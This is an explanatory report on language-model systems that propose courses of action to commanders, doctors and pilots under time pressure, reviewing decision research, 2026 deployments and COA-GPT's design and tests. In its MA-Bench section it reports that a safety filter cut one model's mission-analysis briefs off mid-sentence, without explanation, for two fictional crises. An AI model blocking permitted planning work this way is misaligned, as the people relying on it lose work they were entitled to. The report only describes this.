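# Language models that propose courses of action to people deciding under time pressure

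## What an option is, and how a list of options can help or harm a decision

An option generator is a computer system that lists actions a person could take and leaves the choice to that person. Its users are usually people who have to act before they can think everything through, such as military commanders, emergency doctors, pilots, and people managing floods and fires. Older generators followed fixed rules, or searched through many possible plans and scored them. A growing number now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can read a situation report in ordinary prose and write several proposals within seconds.

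A list of options can include a good action that a hurried person would have missed. It can also leave out the best action, take minutes to read, and stop someone from searching when they were about to find something better. Whether it helps or harms depends on the person, the list and the time available. Much of the evidence comes from older systems or from studies without a computer adviser, because psychologists were studying hurried choices long before language models existed.

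Decision researchers have studied how people choose between options far more than how they come up with them. In the standard experiment, the experimenter gives participants a set of options and they pick one. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, object that ordinary life rarely works like this. Someone who has missed a train and has time to fill, for example, must first think of things to do. The paper is a conceptual analysis, and it presents its definitions as guidelines for later experiments, not as findings.

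### Options, goals, plans and hypotheses

Researchers have used the word "option" for different things. In one study of police officers facing a possible threat, the remark "I think the suspect has a gun" counted as an option because it was relevant to the officers' goal. In a branch of machine learning that groups small actions into larger ones, making dinner is an option and cutting the onion is a part of it. Chess researchers have used the word to mean a move, and sports researchers have used it to mean a particular way of throwing a basketball, with a specific speed, angle and spin.

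Kalis and colleagues propose defining options as "representations of candidates for goal-directed action". An option, in this sense, is an action that a person thinks of as something they might decide to do. This definition sets two conditions. First, an option must exist in someone's mind, whereas a possibility can exist without anyone thinking of it. A visitor who plans to see a painting tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed, still has an option, though it has no chance of success. Second, the person must treat the action as a candidate, so idly picturing a cruise does not make it an option.

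When a machine writes the list, an item becomes an option only when the person reads it and sees it as something they might do. If a doctor stops reading after the third item, the seventh is not an option for that doctor. The option set at the moment of choice consists of the machine's proposals that the person has taken in and anything they thought of themselves. An option can still be impossible. It is viable if someone could carry it out and it would work under the real constraints. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain "viable" in much the same way in *The Machine Staff*, a commentary on military headquarters. Describing a US Air Force planning trial, they say a plan has to work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force.

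Suppose a passenger falls ill on a flight. "Get her to a hospital within the hour" is a goal, "she is having a heart attack" is a hypothesis, and "divert to airport B" is an option. In a real cockpit, the crew's thoughts mix all three, and a generated list can easily do the same.

A goal differs from an option because the person already intends, at least provisionally, to achieve it. Somebody who wants to lose weight can consider exercise, a diet and surgery without intending to do all three. A goal also need not be something the person does themselves. For example, someone's goal may be for a neighbour to apologise. A hypothesis is an explanation rather than a proposed action, but it often determines which actions come to mind. If a pilot believes that an ill passenger has indigestion, they may no longer consider diverting the flight.

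Plans are harder to distinguish from options. Kalis and colleagues describe a plan as a sequence of steps that usually comes with some commitment to carrying them out. A military course of action sets out steps as a plan does, with who does what, where, when and with what resources, but it remains an option until somebody commits to it. A staff may prepare several, knowing that the commander will adopt only one.

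A recommendation is a single option that the system marks as the one to take. "You could divert to B or C" is an option set. "Divert to B" is a recommendation, and so is the same pair of airports with a star beside B. A recommendation changes the pilot's task from choosing between the airports to accepting or rejecting the system's choice.

### What the machine takes over

Deciding involves generating options, evaluating them and choosing one. Stage models of decision-making treat these as separate phases, in which people can go back and generate more options if they dislike all the ones they have evaluated. People also move from general decisions to specific ones, and each decision needs its own options. A commander who has decided to withdraw, for example, then needs options for the route.

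An option generator does some or all of the work of generating options and, in principle, leaves evaluation and choice to the person. In practice it also does some of the evaluation, because any useful generator leaves out some of what could be done. Kalis and colleagues make the same point about people, whose options already carry what they call an "evaluative load". Nobody wondering how to spend the afternoon considers standing on their head, then buying seven cans of tomatoes, then buying eight. A system that shows three actions has excluded countless others by some standard of its own. If it also scores the actions, it takes over more of the evaluation, and if it recommends one, it takes over most of it, leaving the person to approve or refuse.

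People will never act on a possibility they don't see as an option, however carefully they compare the others. This is the main argument both for giving them a list and for worrying about what the list leaves out. Someone who relies wholly on the model for options will miss everything it omits.

A list of options can change what a person is trying to achieve, even though people usually choose a goal before considering how to reach it. Someone with a free day may want to see a film only after looking at the cinema listings. Similarly, a doctor who reads "make the patient comfortable and stop active treatment" among five suggestions may begin to weigh an aim she had not considered. Whether this helps or distracts her depends on the patient.

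Kalis and colleagues report an experiment of their own in which people's behaviour and brain activity differed depending on whether they chose among options they had generated themselves or options somebody else had supplied. They take this as a reason to be cautious about applying laboratory results to everyday life. That caution applies less when a pilot or commander uses an option generator, because they are then given options, as participants are in the laboratory. The older experiments on supplied options therefore become more relevant, although a pilot, unlike most experimental participants, may still think of an option that is not on the list.

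### Two kinds of time pressure

A person is under time pressure when a deadline, or the consequences of delay, leaves them less time than they need to compare all the options fully. A longer list can therefore create time pressure where there was none. If each airport takes three minutes to assess, a person with ten minutes has time to compare two airports but not five.

With a hard deadline, delay does no harm until a certain moment and then does a great deal. An aircraft with fuel for ten more minutes of circling is as well off deciding in the ninth minute as in the first, provided the decision comes by the tenth. In other cases, every minute of delay does harm, as when a patient is bleeding or a fire is spreading. Many emergencies combine the two. For example, a stroke patient loses brain tissue continuously, and some treatments stop being available after a set number of hours.

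The value of a fast model depends on which kind of time pressure the person faces. If every minute of delay adds harm, a list that saves seven minutes always helps. Under a hard deadline, the same seven minutes don't help a person who would have decided in time anyway, unless they use them to compare the options better. If the person would have missed the deadline, those minutes may be decisive. Nobody can therefore judge the value of "options within seconds" without knowing what harm the delay would have done.

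### Three places to lose

A hurried decision can fall short of the best possible result in three ways, and it helps to measure them on one scale.

- The loss from the list is the value of the best available option minus the value of the best option in the set.
- The loss from the choice is the value of the best option in the set minus the value of the option chosen.
- The loss from delay is what the person loses because the decision took time.

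Their sum is the difference between what happened and the ideal, which is to take the best available option at once. For a person working without a machine, the list of options is whatever came to mind.

Suppose a pilot has to divert and can reach three airports. Airport A is worth 90 points, B is worth 80 and C is worth 60, and each minute spent deciding subtracts 1 point. An option generator lists only B and C, and the pilot chooses C after 5 minutes. The pilot loses 10 points because the list omitted A (90 − 80), 20 by choosing C over B (80 − 60) and 5 through the delay, for a total of 35.

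Without the machine, the same pilot thinks only of C and takes it after 12 minutes. The loss from the list is now 90 − 60 = 30. The loss from the choice is zero, because C is the only option the pilot considers. The delay adds 12, for a total loss of 42.

The machine's list helped by 7 points, although it missed the best airport and the pilot chose badly from it. The whole improvement came from the 7 minutes saved. With or without the machine, the aircraft lands at C and the losses from list and choice add up to 30. The machine moved 20 of those points from the list loss to the choice loss, by showing the pilot a better airport that he then ignored.

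If the example changes slightly, the list harms the decision instead of helping it. Suppose a more experienced pilot, working alone, would have found A after 12 minutes and lost 12 points. With the list, she stops looking, takes B after 5 minutes and loses 15 points. She decided faster and chose the best option on the list, but she still did worse than she would have without it.

| Pilot and conditions | Options considered | Airport taken | Loss from list | Loss from choice | Loss from delay | Total |
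|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, with the list | B, C | C | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| First pilot, alone | C | C | 30 | 0 | 12 | 42 |
| Experienced pilot, with the list | B, C | B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Experienced pilot, alone | A | A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Whether the list helps depends as much on the kind of time pressure as on the pilot. If the first pilot faces a hard deadline at 20 minutes instead of a running penalty, he loses 30 points with or without the machine, so the list is useless to him. If the deadline is at 10 minutes, the list saves the flight, because without it he would still be thinking when the fuel ran out.

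In a real decision nobody knows that A is worth 90, so researchers have to estimate such values from expert ratings, simulations or later outcomes, any of which can be wrong. The division is still useful for reading studies, because many of them measure only one of the losses. An experiment that records how fast people decided measures the delay. One in which experts grade a machine's proposals measures the quality of the list, but not which proposal a tired officer would pick. When a study records only the final choice, readers cannot tell whether a bad result came from a bad list or from choosing badly from a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

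### Where such systems stood in 2026

The US military has the most prominent option generator in or near official use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds" and do not select or strike targets themselves. The department developed the system with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The announcement names two suppliers, Palantir and the smaller firm Lumbra, and gives no figures on how good the options are.

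The announcement uses "launched" loosely, since it also promises testing "throughout development and fielding", and the Pentagon's project page on ai.mil describes Agent Network as "development and experimentation" for uses that run from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. It is safest to think of Agent Network as a system that the military is fielding and testing at the same time. Palantir's older Maven Smart System, which fuses data for commanders and speeds up targeting, is in wide use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. A new function could spread quickly if Palantir built it into Maven, but these figures don't measure how many commanders choose from Agent Network's lists.

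Outsiders have few ways to find out. A Defense Department intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026), though the official was speaking of the department's many agent projects, not Agent Network in particular. The office in charge has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence". The office says its programmes continue without interruption, but *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that its website now names only two officials.

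ChatGPT Mil is deployed as a general tool for work on planning papers, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon put this version of OpenAI's chatbot on its GenAI.mil platform on 31 August 2026 for sensitive but unclassified work, alongside Google's Gemini and the chatbot Grok (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). The platform had passed a million users within two months of opening, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. ChatGPT Mil generates options when a staff officer asks it what the unit could do, but the launch announcements contain no information on how often that happens. Systems built specifically to draft military courses of action with a language model, such as the US Army's COA-GPT, come from research.

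Emergency medicine has at least one system in daily use. Shaked, at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, analyses the data of every patient in the emergency departments and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that it had been running for six months by July 2026. The diagnoses are hypotheses and the treatments are options, and one reported case shows how a hypothesis can affect the options. A young woman arrived with what looked like a stroke. Shaked pointed to a complex dental procedure two weeks earlier, a specialist found inflamed gums, and the team dropped an emergency scan. The case comes from *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), a page by American Friends of Rambam, a supporters' group that has an incentive to pick good cases. The developers also say that Shaked cut an hour from admissions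 and 25 minutes from the wait for a specialist. Even if accurate, those figures measure delay, not whether doctors chose better treatments.

Shaked is unusual in suggesting treatments. Most of the emergency-department tools in the 2026 review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* use older statistical methods, most often random forests, to predict outcomes such as sepsis or admission to hospital. A prediction can prompt a doctor to act, but it doesn't list actions she could take. The GPT-4o tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, is a clearer example of a language model that lists actions in routine care. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the model reads the notes when a clinician clicks a button, then returns possible diagnoses, tests and treatments that the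 clinician may follow or ignore. However, Penda's clinics provide primary care, where decisions are usually less urgent than in an emergency department.

Civil emergency management lags behind, at least in what has been documented. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, note that almost nothing has been published on which AI products emergency managers can buy. Their study for the think tank RAND, together with parallel work by Aspen Digital, identified more than 1,100 products from over 700 companies. StateScoop reports that vendors have concentrated on response tasks such as monitoring hazards and assessing damage. Those products give managers information about the disaster but leave them to come up with possible actions themselves. One planned system, C2AI, would go further and send proposed actions to incident commanders for approval, through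 a mapping application that already has 70,000 military and civilian users. SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike*, which reads like a vendor's account, says engineers are still designing that link.

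## How people find options on their own when time is short

Most research on how people find options on their own has studied firefighters, chess players and young athletes. Experienced people in a hurry often consider only one action, and it is usually workable. How often it is also the best depends heavily on their skill.

### Recognising a situation and testing one action

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began interviewing fire commanders about hard decisions, expecting to hear how they had weighed one option against another. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's own training company, ShadowBox Training, the first chief they met said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol, but the protocol was unwritten.

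Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes a cycle that starts from experience:

1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind. Recognition brings expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which cues matter, some realistic goals and a typical response.
2. The typical response becomes the only option under consideration.
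3. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular place.
4. If it works in imagination, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and moves on to the next most typical response only if that fails.

In the simplest cases, which are probably the most common, the commander skips the third step and acts at once.

The commander at one chemical plant fire adapted a standard response without drawing up a list of alternatives. Normally he would have smothered the flames with foam, but nearby storage tanks were in danger of exploding, and water cools tanks better than foam does. Using both together would have diluted the foam, so he sprayed water until he could tell from the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks that they had cooled, then shut it off and applied foam.

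Sometimes the first step goes wrong. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. The researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect were an unusual combination.

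Both cases come from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), which is based on interviews with 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. In 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works. Officers compared options in 18 and had to invent a response in the other 11. They made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

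Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station. It burned for almost a week, and the local crews had never dealt with anything like it. They conferred in groups, often for hours, and eventually called in consultants. These veteran firefighters started comparing options when they lacked relevant experience and had the time.

The interviews have weaknesses. Officers were recalling events that were sometimes years old, and most could not name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers sometimes suggested one. Nobody formally checked whether two researchers would classify the same decision the same way. The study shows that officers seldom compare options, but it did not examine whether they decided well, so it cannot show how much they lost by not thinking of other options.

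### Whether the first idea is the best one

Chess can be used to test how good people's first options are, because grandmasters and computers can grade every move. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned in each position while thinking aloud. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves acceptable, so a move picked at random would have been acceptable about one-sixth of the time. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 were acceptable, or about two-thirds.

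These results strongly support the idea that skilled people start with a workable option. However, more than a third of the first moves were not acceptable, even from skilled players, and an acceptable move can still be much worse than the best one.

*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) developed a related idea into a heuristic, or simple rule for deciding. A person using it thinks of better options earlier, stops after two or three, and usually chooses the first. People who keep generating options should choose worse, since later options tend to be weaker and each gives them another chance to abandon a good one. In Klein's model, by contrast, a commander thinks of a second action only after rejecting the first.

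Johnson and Raab tested the heuristic on athletes in a realistic sports situation. Strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions.

Young footballers followed much the same pattern. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *A Developmental Perspective on Option Generation and Selection*, showed match clips to 73 boys aged 6 to 13 at a professional club's academy. Each clip froze just before the player with the ball had to act. The boys had either 7.5 or 30 seconds to mark up to six possible actions on a tablet and then picked one. Two coaches scored the actions out of 10.

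With the shorter limit, the boys listed fewer actions (1.70 on average, against 2.15) and chose better ones (5.39 against 4.60). Their first ideas were also better by a full point, although they came up with them in under a second on average, so the deadline did more than cut off weaker later ideas. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with adult footballers, a time limit reduced the number of relevant options but did not change the quality of their decisions.

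When the boys had listed more than one action, they still chose the first 63% of the time. The researchers counted 44% of those trials as cases where the boys chose the first action although it was not the best. That count is hard to reconcile with the coaches' scores, which averaged 5.2 for first actions and 3.6 for second ones, so the averages are safer to rely on.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) compared 34 chess players of different strengths. For each of four positions, the players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four more minutes to choose a final move. They listed about three moves per position on average.

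| Group | Players | Average chess rating | Moves listed | Average move quality (out of 5) | First move better than later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 10 | 2,506 | 3.58 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Experts | 14 | 2,227 | 3.04 | 3.26 | No clear difference |
| Advanced players | 10 | 1,659 | 2.75 | 2.60 | No clear difference |

Only the masters listed their best move first. They also listed more moves than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers had predicted the opposite. The weaker groups often left the second and third places blank, which makes any order among their moves harder to detect.

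Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players whose ratings were mostly below those of the original experts. The players listed 2.2 moves on average, and their first move was not significantly better than their later ones. They kept it as their final choice in 37.3% of cases. The paper takes this as a sign that they relied on take-the-first, but they dropped their first move more often than they kept it. Skill seems to improve the first move players think of, but here too the stronger players tended to list more moves, especially in tactical positions, where a single mistake can decide the game.

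The benefit of listing few options may also depend on what the person can see. In an experiment by Murphy and colleagues, people had to anticipate what an opponent would do, so the options they listed were hypotheses rather than courses of action. Longer lists were associated with worse performance when participants watched video, but not when they watched animations that left out the opponent's body language.

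It is less clear whether the best players gain anything from extra time. In Medvegy and colleagues' study, masters chose as well in 15 seconds as after four more minutes, while weaker players improved. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) similarly found that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual strength when he faced about half a dozen grandmasters at once and had far less time for each move. But these results come from only ten masters and one grandmaster.

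A much larger dataset suggests the opposite. Yuval Salant and Jörg Spenkuch analysed 227 million moves from the website Lichess, focusing on endgames in which a computer can determine with certainty whether each move wins, draws or loses. According to NBER's *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* (2022), more time helped players cope with complicated moves, and helped better players more. The studies may be compatible, since a five-point scale can miss small improvements and endgames often require exact calculation.

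Salant and Spenkuch's main finding is that players satisfice, meaning they take the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. Players often passed over a winning move that took many turns to pay off and chose an equally good but simpler one. They also made more mistakes when more of the available moves were bad, but having more moves did not in itself lead to more mistakes. Klein's commanders satisfice too, but they start with the response that experience suggests, whereas people in Salant and Spenkuch's model examine the options in random order.

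### Good options that people never think of

Taking the first workable action saves time, but the person never finds out what else was possible. Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied this problem under the name "act generation". Gettys's *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* covers three years of this work for the US Office of Naval Research, and the group published a further evaluation in 1987. In several experiments, they found that people who were asked to suggest actions that might solve a problem produced impoverished lists.

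Offering people substantial sums of money did not improve the number or quality of the actions they thought of, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. People can't easily notice that a good action is missing, because they would have to think of it first. Experiments with fault trees (diagrams of what might go wrong) suggest that people also overlook gaps in lists written by others.

In a chess study by Raab and colleagues, players came up with the best move in about 7% of cases under time pressure and 13% with more time. Together, the players settled on 11 to 19 different moves in each position, though many of those were blunders.

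How much a player loses by overlooking the best move depends on the position. In one tactical position, the best move left White ahead by 1.6 on a chess engine's scale, where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn. The next best move that any player chose left White behind by 1.1. A player who overlooked the best move therefore lost at least 2.7 points, however carefully they compared the other moves. In a quieter position, the loss could be as little as half a point. Similarly, a commander loses little by settling on a typical response if it is nearly as good as the alternatives, but in a chess position like the first one, the same habit can lose the game.

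The two lines of research are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Klein asked whether experienced people find an option that works, while Gettys asked how much people leave out. A fire commander can take ten seconds to find a sound way to attack a fire and still miss a much better one.

### One plan or several

Under traditional US Army doctrine, a staff develops several courses of action, compares them against set criteria and recommends one to the commander. Klein argues that experienced officers seldom work this way when time is short. He cites a study of real air-defence incidents on Navy cruisers, in which officers compared options less than 5% of the time. In studies of groups including tank platoon leaders, firefighters and brigade planners, experienced people made between 50% and 95% of their decisions by recognising a familiar kind of situation.

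Klein also thinks that working on one plan can produce a better result than choosing among several. An officer who imagines a plan unfolding can spot its weak points and fix them, whereas a staff that scores three plans may simply pick the one with the highest score. Earlier attempts to train people in formal comparison had mostly failed, and computer aids built on the same method were less useful for more complex problems. By 1997 the Army had changed its staff manual, FM 101-5, to encourage recognition alongside analysis. Klein was not neutral, since the Army had funded much of this research and he was writing to show its value.

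Officers rarely compare options, but this does not prove that they are right not to. Klein argues that comparison seldom matters much. If one option is clearly better, nobody needs a formal analysis to see it, and if two are close, picking the wrong one does little harm. This argument holds only if people can tell how close the options are. In the tactical position above, two grandmasters rated the best and second-best moves only a point apart on a five-point scale, while the engine rated the best move as winning and the second-best as losing. The argument also covers only the options people have already thought of, and the worst mistake may be overlooking a better one.

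Klein accepts that comparing options suits novices, people with plenty of time, groups with conflicting priorities, and anyone who must justify the choice or find the best possible answer. A division staff planning tomorrow's attack fits several of these descriptions, but a company commander whose attack is failing now probably fits none. Sound doctrine written for the staff can therefore be bad advice for the commander.

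The remaining disagreement is about how staff should spend their effort. Preparing three plans protects against a missed option only if the plans are real alternatives, and work on the second and third takes time away from improving the first. A language model changes this trade-off by drafting the extra plans in seconds, but it does much less to reduce the time people need to check them.

### What a list could add for novices and experts

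If these findings carry over to model-generated lists, a list should help novices more with finding options and experts more with questioning their first idea. Novices have more to gain because their first idea is less reliable. But judging an action by imagining how it will unfold also takes experience, and Klein warns that novices make errors with formal comparison too. A novice given a good list might therefore still choose badly from it, like the pilot who was shown a better airport and flew to the worse one. The Lichess results suggest that the share of good options on the list matters more than its length. Two sound actions with a note on how each could fail would probably help a novice more than eight of mixed quality.

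Experts often think of a workable action before they could finish reading a model's list of options. More options of the same kind would mostly slow them down. They would gain more from an action outside their usual repertoire, or from a warning that they have misread the situation. The officer in the burning house, for example, needed to know about the fire in the basement more than he needed better ways to spray water. Klein likewise recommends helping experienced people understand the situation rather than compare options.

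A system cannot rely on rank or years of service alone, however. The crews at the pumping station were seasoned firefighters, but they were close to novices at fighting that fire. It matters whether the person has met this kind of situation before, and someone who has misread it may feel sure that they have.

None of the experiments above tested whether a supplied list helps novices and experts differently, because in all of them people produced their own options. The fire researchers had a category for commanders who chose among options supplied by someone else, but none of the 156 decisions fell into it. Chess would suit a direct test because an engine can evaluate every move. Researchers could give strong and weak players the same list of moves under the same deadline, and compare their choices with those of similar players working alone. They would also need to record which moves each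 player had thought of before seeing the list, to tell whether it gave the player a better move or led them to drop one they already had.

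## How a language model produces a set of options

COA-GPT, a system from the US Army Research Laboratory, generates options, and its designers published its prompts along with their test results. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, ran it on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, so its scores are out of date. Its steps are still worth studying, because a newer model would need much the same inputs and leave the commander with much the same work.

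### From mission text to battle plan

COA-GPT takes a mission written in ordinary English. In the published test, a force had to cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. A second passage describes the terrain, in this case four named bridges and the coordinates of their exits. A data file lists every unit on both sides with its type and position. Some runs also included a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.

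The system adds standing instructions to this material. They give the model the role of a commander's assistant and supply only a few sentences of military doctrine, covering six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The designers relied on in-context learning, in which the model adapts its output to the contents of the prompt, and did not retrain the model on military plans.

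The instructions also require each course of action to have a name, a short account of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. Each command orders a unit either to move to a point, fighting anything it meets on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. The account must explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable in its costs and risks, suitable for the mission and significantly different from the other plans.

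COA-GPT shows the commander each plan as arrows on a map with a summary. The commander picks one and types corrections, and the model redrafts it. Drafting takes seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes. COA-GPT runs a plan through a simulated battle and reports the results only after the commander approves it.

### What the simulated battles measured

The simulator was a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units attacked 17 enemy units, which mostly held fixed positions at the crossings and fired on anything in range. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat over a bridge.

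Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. The version that received only text and no corrections scored higher on average than all the earlier AI systems in the comparison, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The version that also received an image merely matched those systems until it got corrections. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times.

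The expert lost the fewest friendly units, but had the advantage of steering them by mouse and keyboard throughout. COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, which may be why it lost more friendly units than the other systems did.

The corrections were also a limited test, because they were the same two scripted messages every time. One sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other told the scout which bridge to take and split most of the remaining force between the two enemy artillery units. The experiment shows that COA-GPT could follow sensible advice, but it didn't test whether a commander under time pressure would think of that advice.

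Corrections raised the average score and narrowed the spread. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the spread came mainly from differences between the plans. The 50 runs for each version therefore provide little more evidence than five plans would, and the corrections probably narrowed the spread partly by making the plans more alike. The test prompt asked for a single course of action, so nobody chose between plans. A commander choosing from a list could do better than its average plan, but only by recognising a better one.

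COA-GPT was also given an unusually well-defined problem, in which the position of every enemy unit was known. A real staff must first work out what the problem is from incomplete and conflicting reports, a step US doctrine calls mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this step. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62% of the items.

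Models did best on facts that a single document stated outright (58%) and worst on judgments they had to infer (33%). About six in ten failures were omissions. A safety filter also cut Claude Fable 5.1 off mid-sentence, without explanation, in every brief it wrote for one crisis and four of the five it wrote for another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs for comparison, so a real staff might not have done better. But anything a model overlooks at this stage can be missing from every plan it then drafts, and reading more of those plans won't reveal the omission.

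Producing a good list of options is still an early step in planning. In the framework behind the US Air Force's planning experiments, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

### The trial at Fort Irwin

COA-GPT moved from a video game to an Army exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, which ran at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an interface that lets leaders draw on a shared map to show the system their intent. The stated aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

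The laboratory published this account on 24 July, while the exercise was still running. It contains no results, including on the quality of the plans, how long soldiers took to check them or how often anyone adopted one. It describes COA-GPT as an experimental testbed. The next steps are to gather more soldier feedback and to research how such tools change a planning staff's work.

### Drawing several options from one model

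A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different plans on different runs. A program can collect several options by sending the prompt many times, which is called repeated sampling. It can also ask for a list in a single prompt. The model then has the first two plans in its context when it writes the third, so it can avoid repeating them.

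Repeated sampling has no such safeguard. If a model proposes crossing at the northern bridge in 10% of its answers, ten independent samples will miss that plan about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 20 samples about 12% of the time. If the model proposes it in only 2% of its answers, ten samples will miss it about 82% of the time. COA-GPT instructs the model to write plans that differ from one another, but in the test the model apparently wrote each plan separately, with no others to compare.

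Running a model again and asking it for a longer list both bring diminishing returns. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted the distinct strategies that four models used on maths problems. The total rose from 144 in the first run to 167 after a second and 177 after a third. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list answers to simple questions with many correct answers. GPT-4o covered 48% of the valid answers in lists of up to ten items, 67% in lists of up to 20 and 90% in lists of up to 50. Nobody can calculate that percentage for battle plans, because there is no complete list of good plans to compare against.

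A program can also combine the two methods. *Rushes* (2026) describes one that writes choices for interactive stories. It prompts the model for a set number of things the user could do next, each unique and specific enough to act on, and repeats the request until it has enough options.

### Counting distinct plans

Ten plans from a language model may include only two or three distinct ones, because many are the same plan in different words. Counting the distinct ones requires a rule for when two plans are the same. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) treats two solutions to a maths problem as the same if they share a core mechanism and differ only in style. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a finer rule, which separates solutions that share a general approach but differ in a crucial intermediate step. Two plans that send the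 main force over the same bridge but use the helicopters differently might count as one plan under the first rule and two under the second.

Once someone has sorted the plans into clusters, a single figure can express how varied the list is. The effective number of options is the exponential of the entropy of the cluster shares:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of the plans in each cluster, and the sum runs over all the clusters. Suppose a model drafts ten plans. In six, the attack crosses the southern bridge; in three, it crosses the northern bridge; and in one, the northern attack is a feint. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230 to the entropy. The total is 0.898, and its exponential is 2.45, so the ten plans count as about 2.5 distinct ones.

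The figure would be 1 if all ten options were the same plan and 10 if all were different. Here it is below three, the number of distinct plans, because most of the options are versions of one plan. An officer with time to read only three of the ten, in random order, has a 30% chance of seeing the feint and a one-in-six chance of seeing only versions of the southern attack. If a program merged the near-duplicates first, the officer could read all three distinct plans in the same time.

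The effective number depends on the rule for deciding which plans count as the same. If a finer rule splits the six southern attacks into two groups of three, the effective number rises from 2.5 to 3.7, although the plans haven't changed. The measure also ignores quality. Ten different bad plans have an effective number of 10, while ten copies of the best available plan have an effective number of 1, even though they involve no loss from the list.

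### Why the options resemble each other

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of many models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

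However, two answers can be highly similar without containing the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some repetition.

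Counting ideas directly avoids this problem and can still reveal heavy repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of their 12 topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity.

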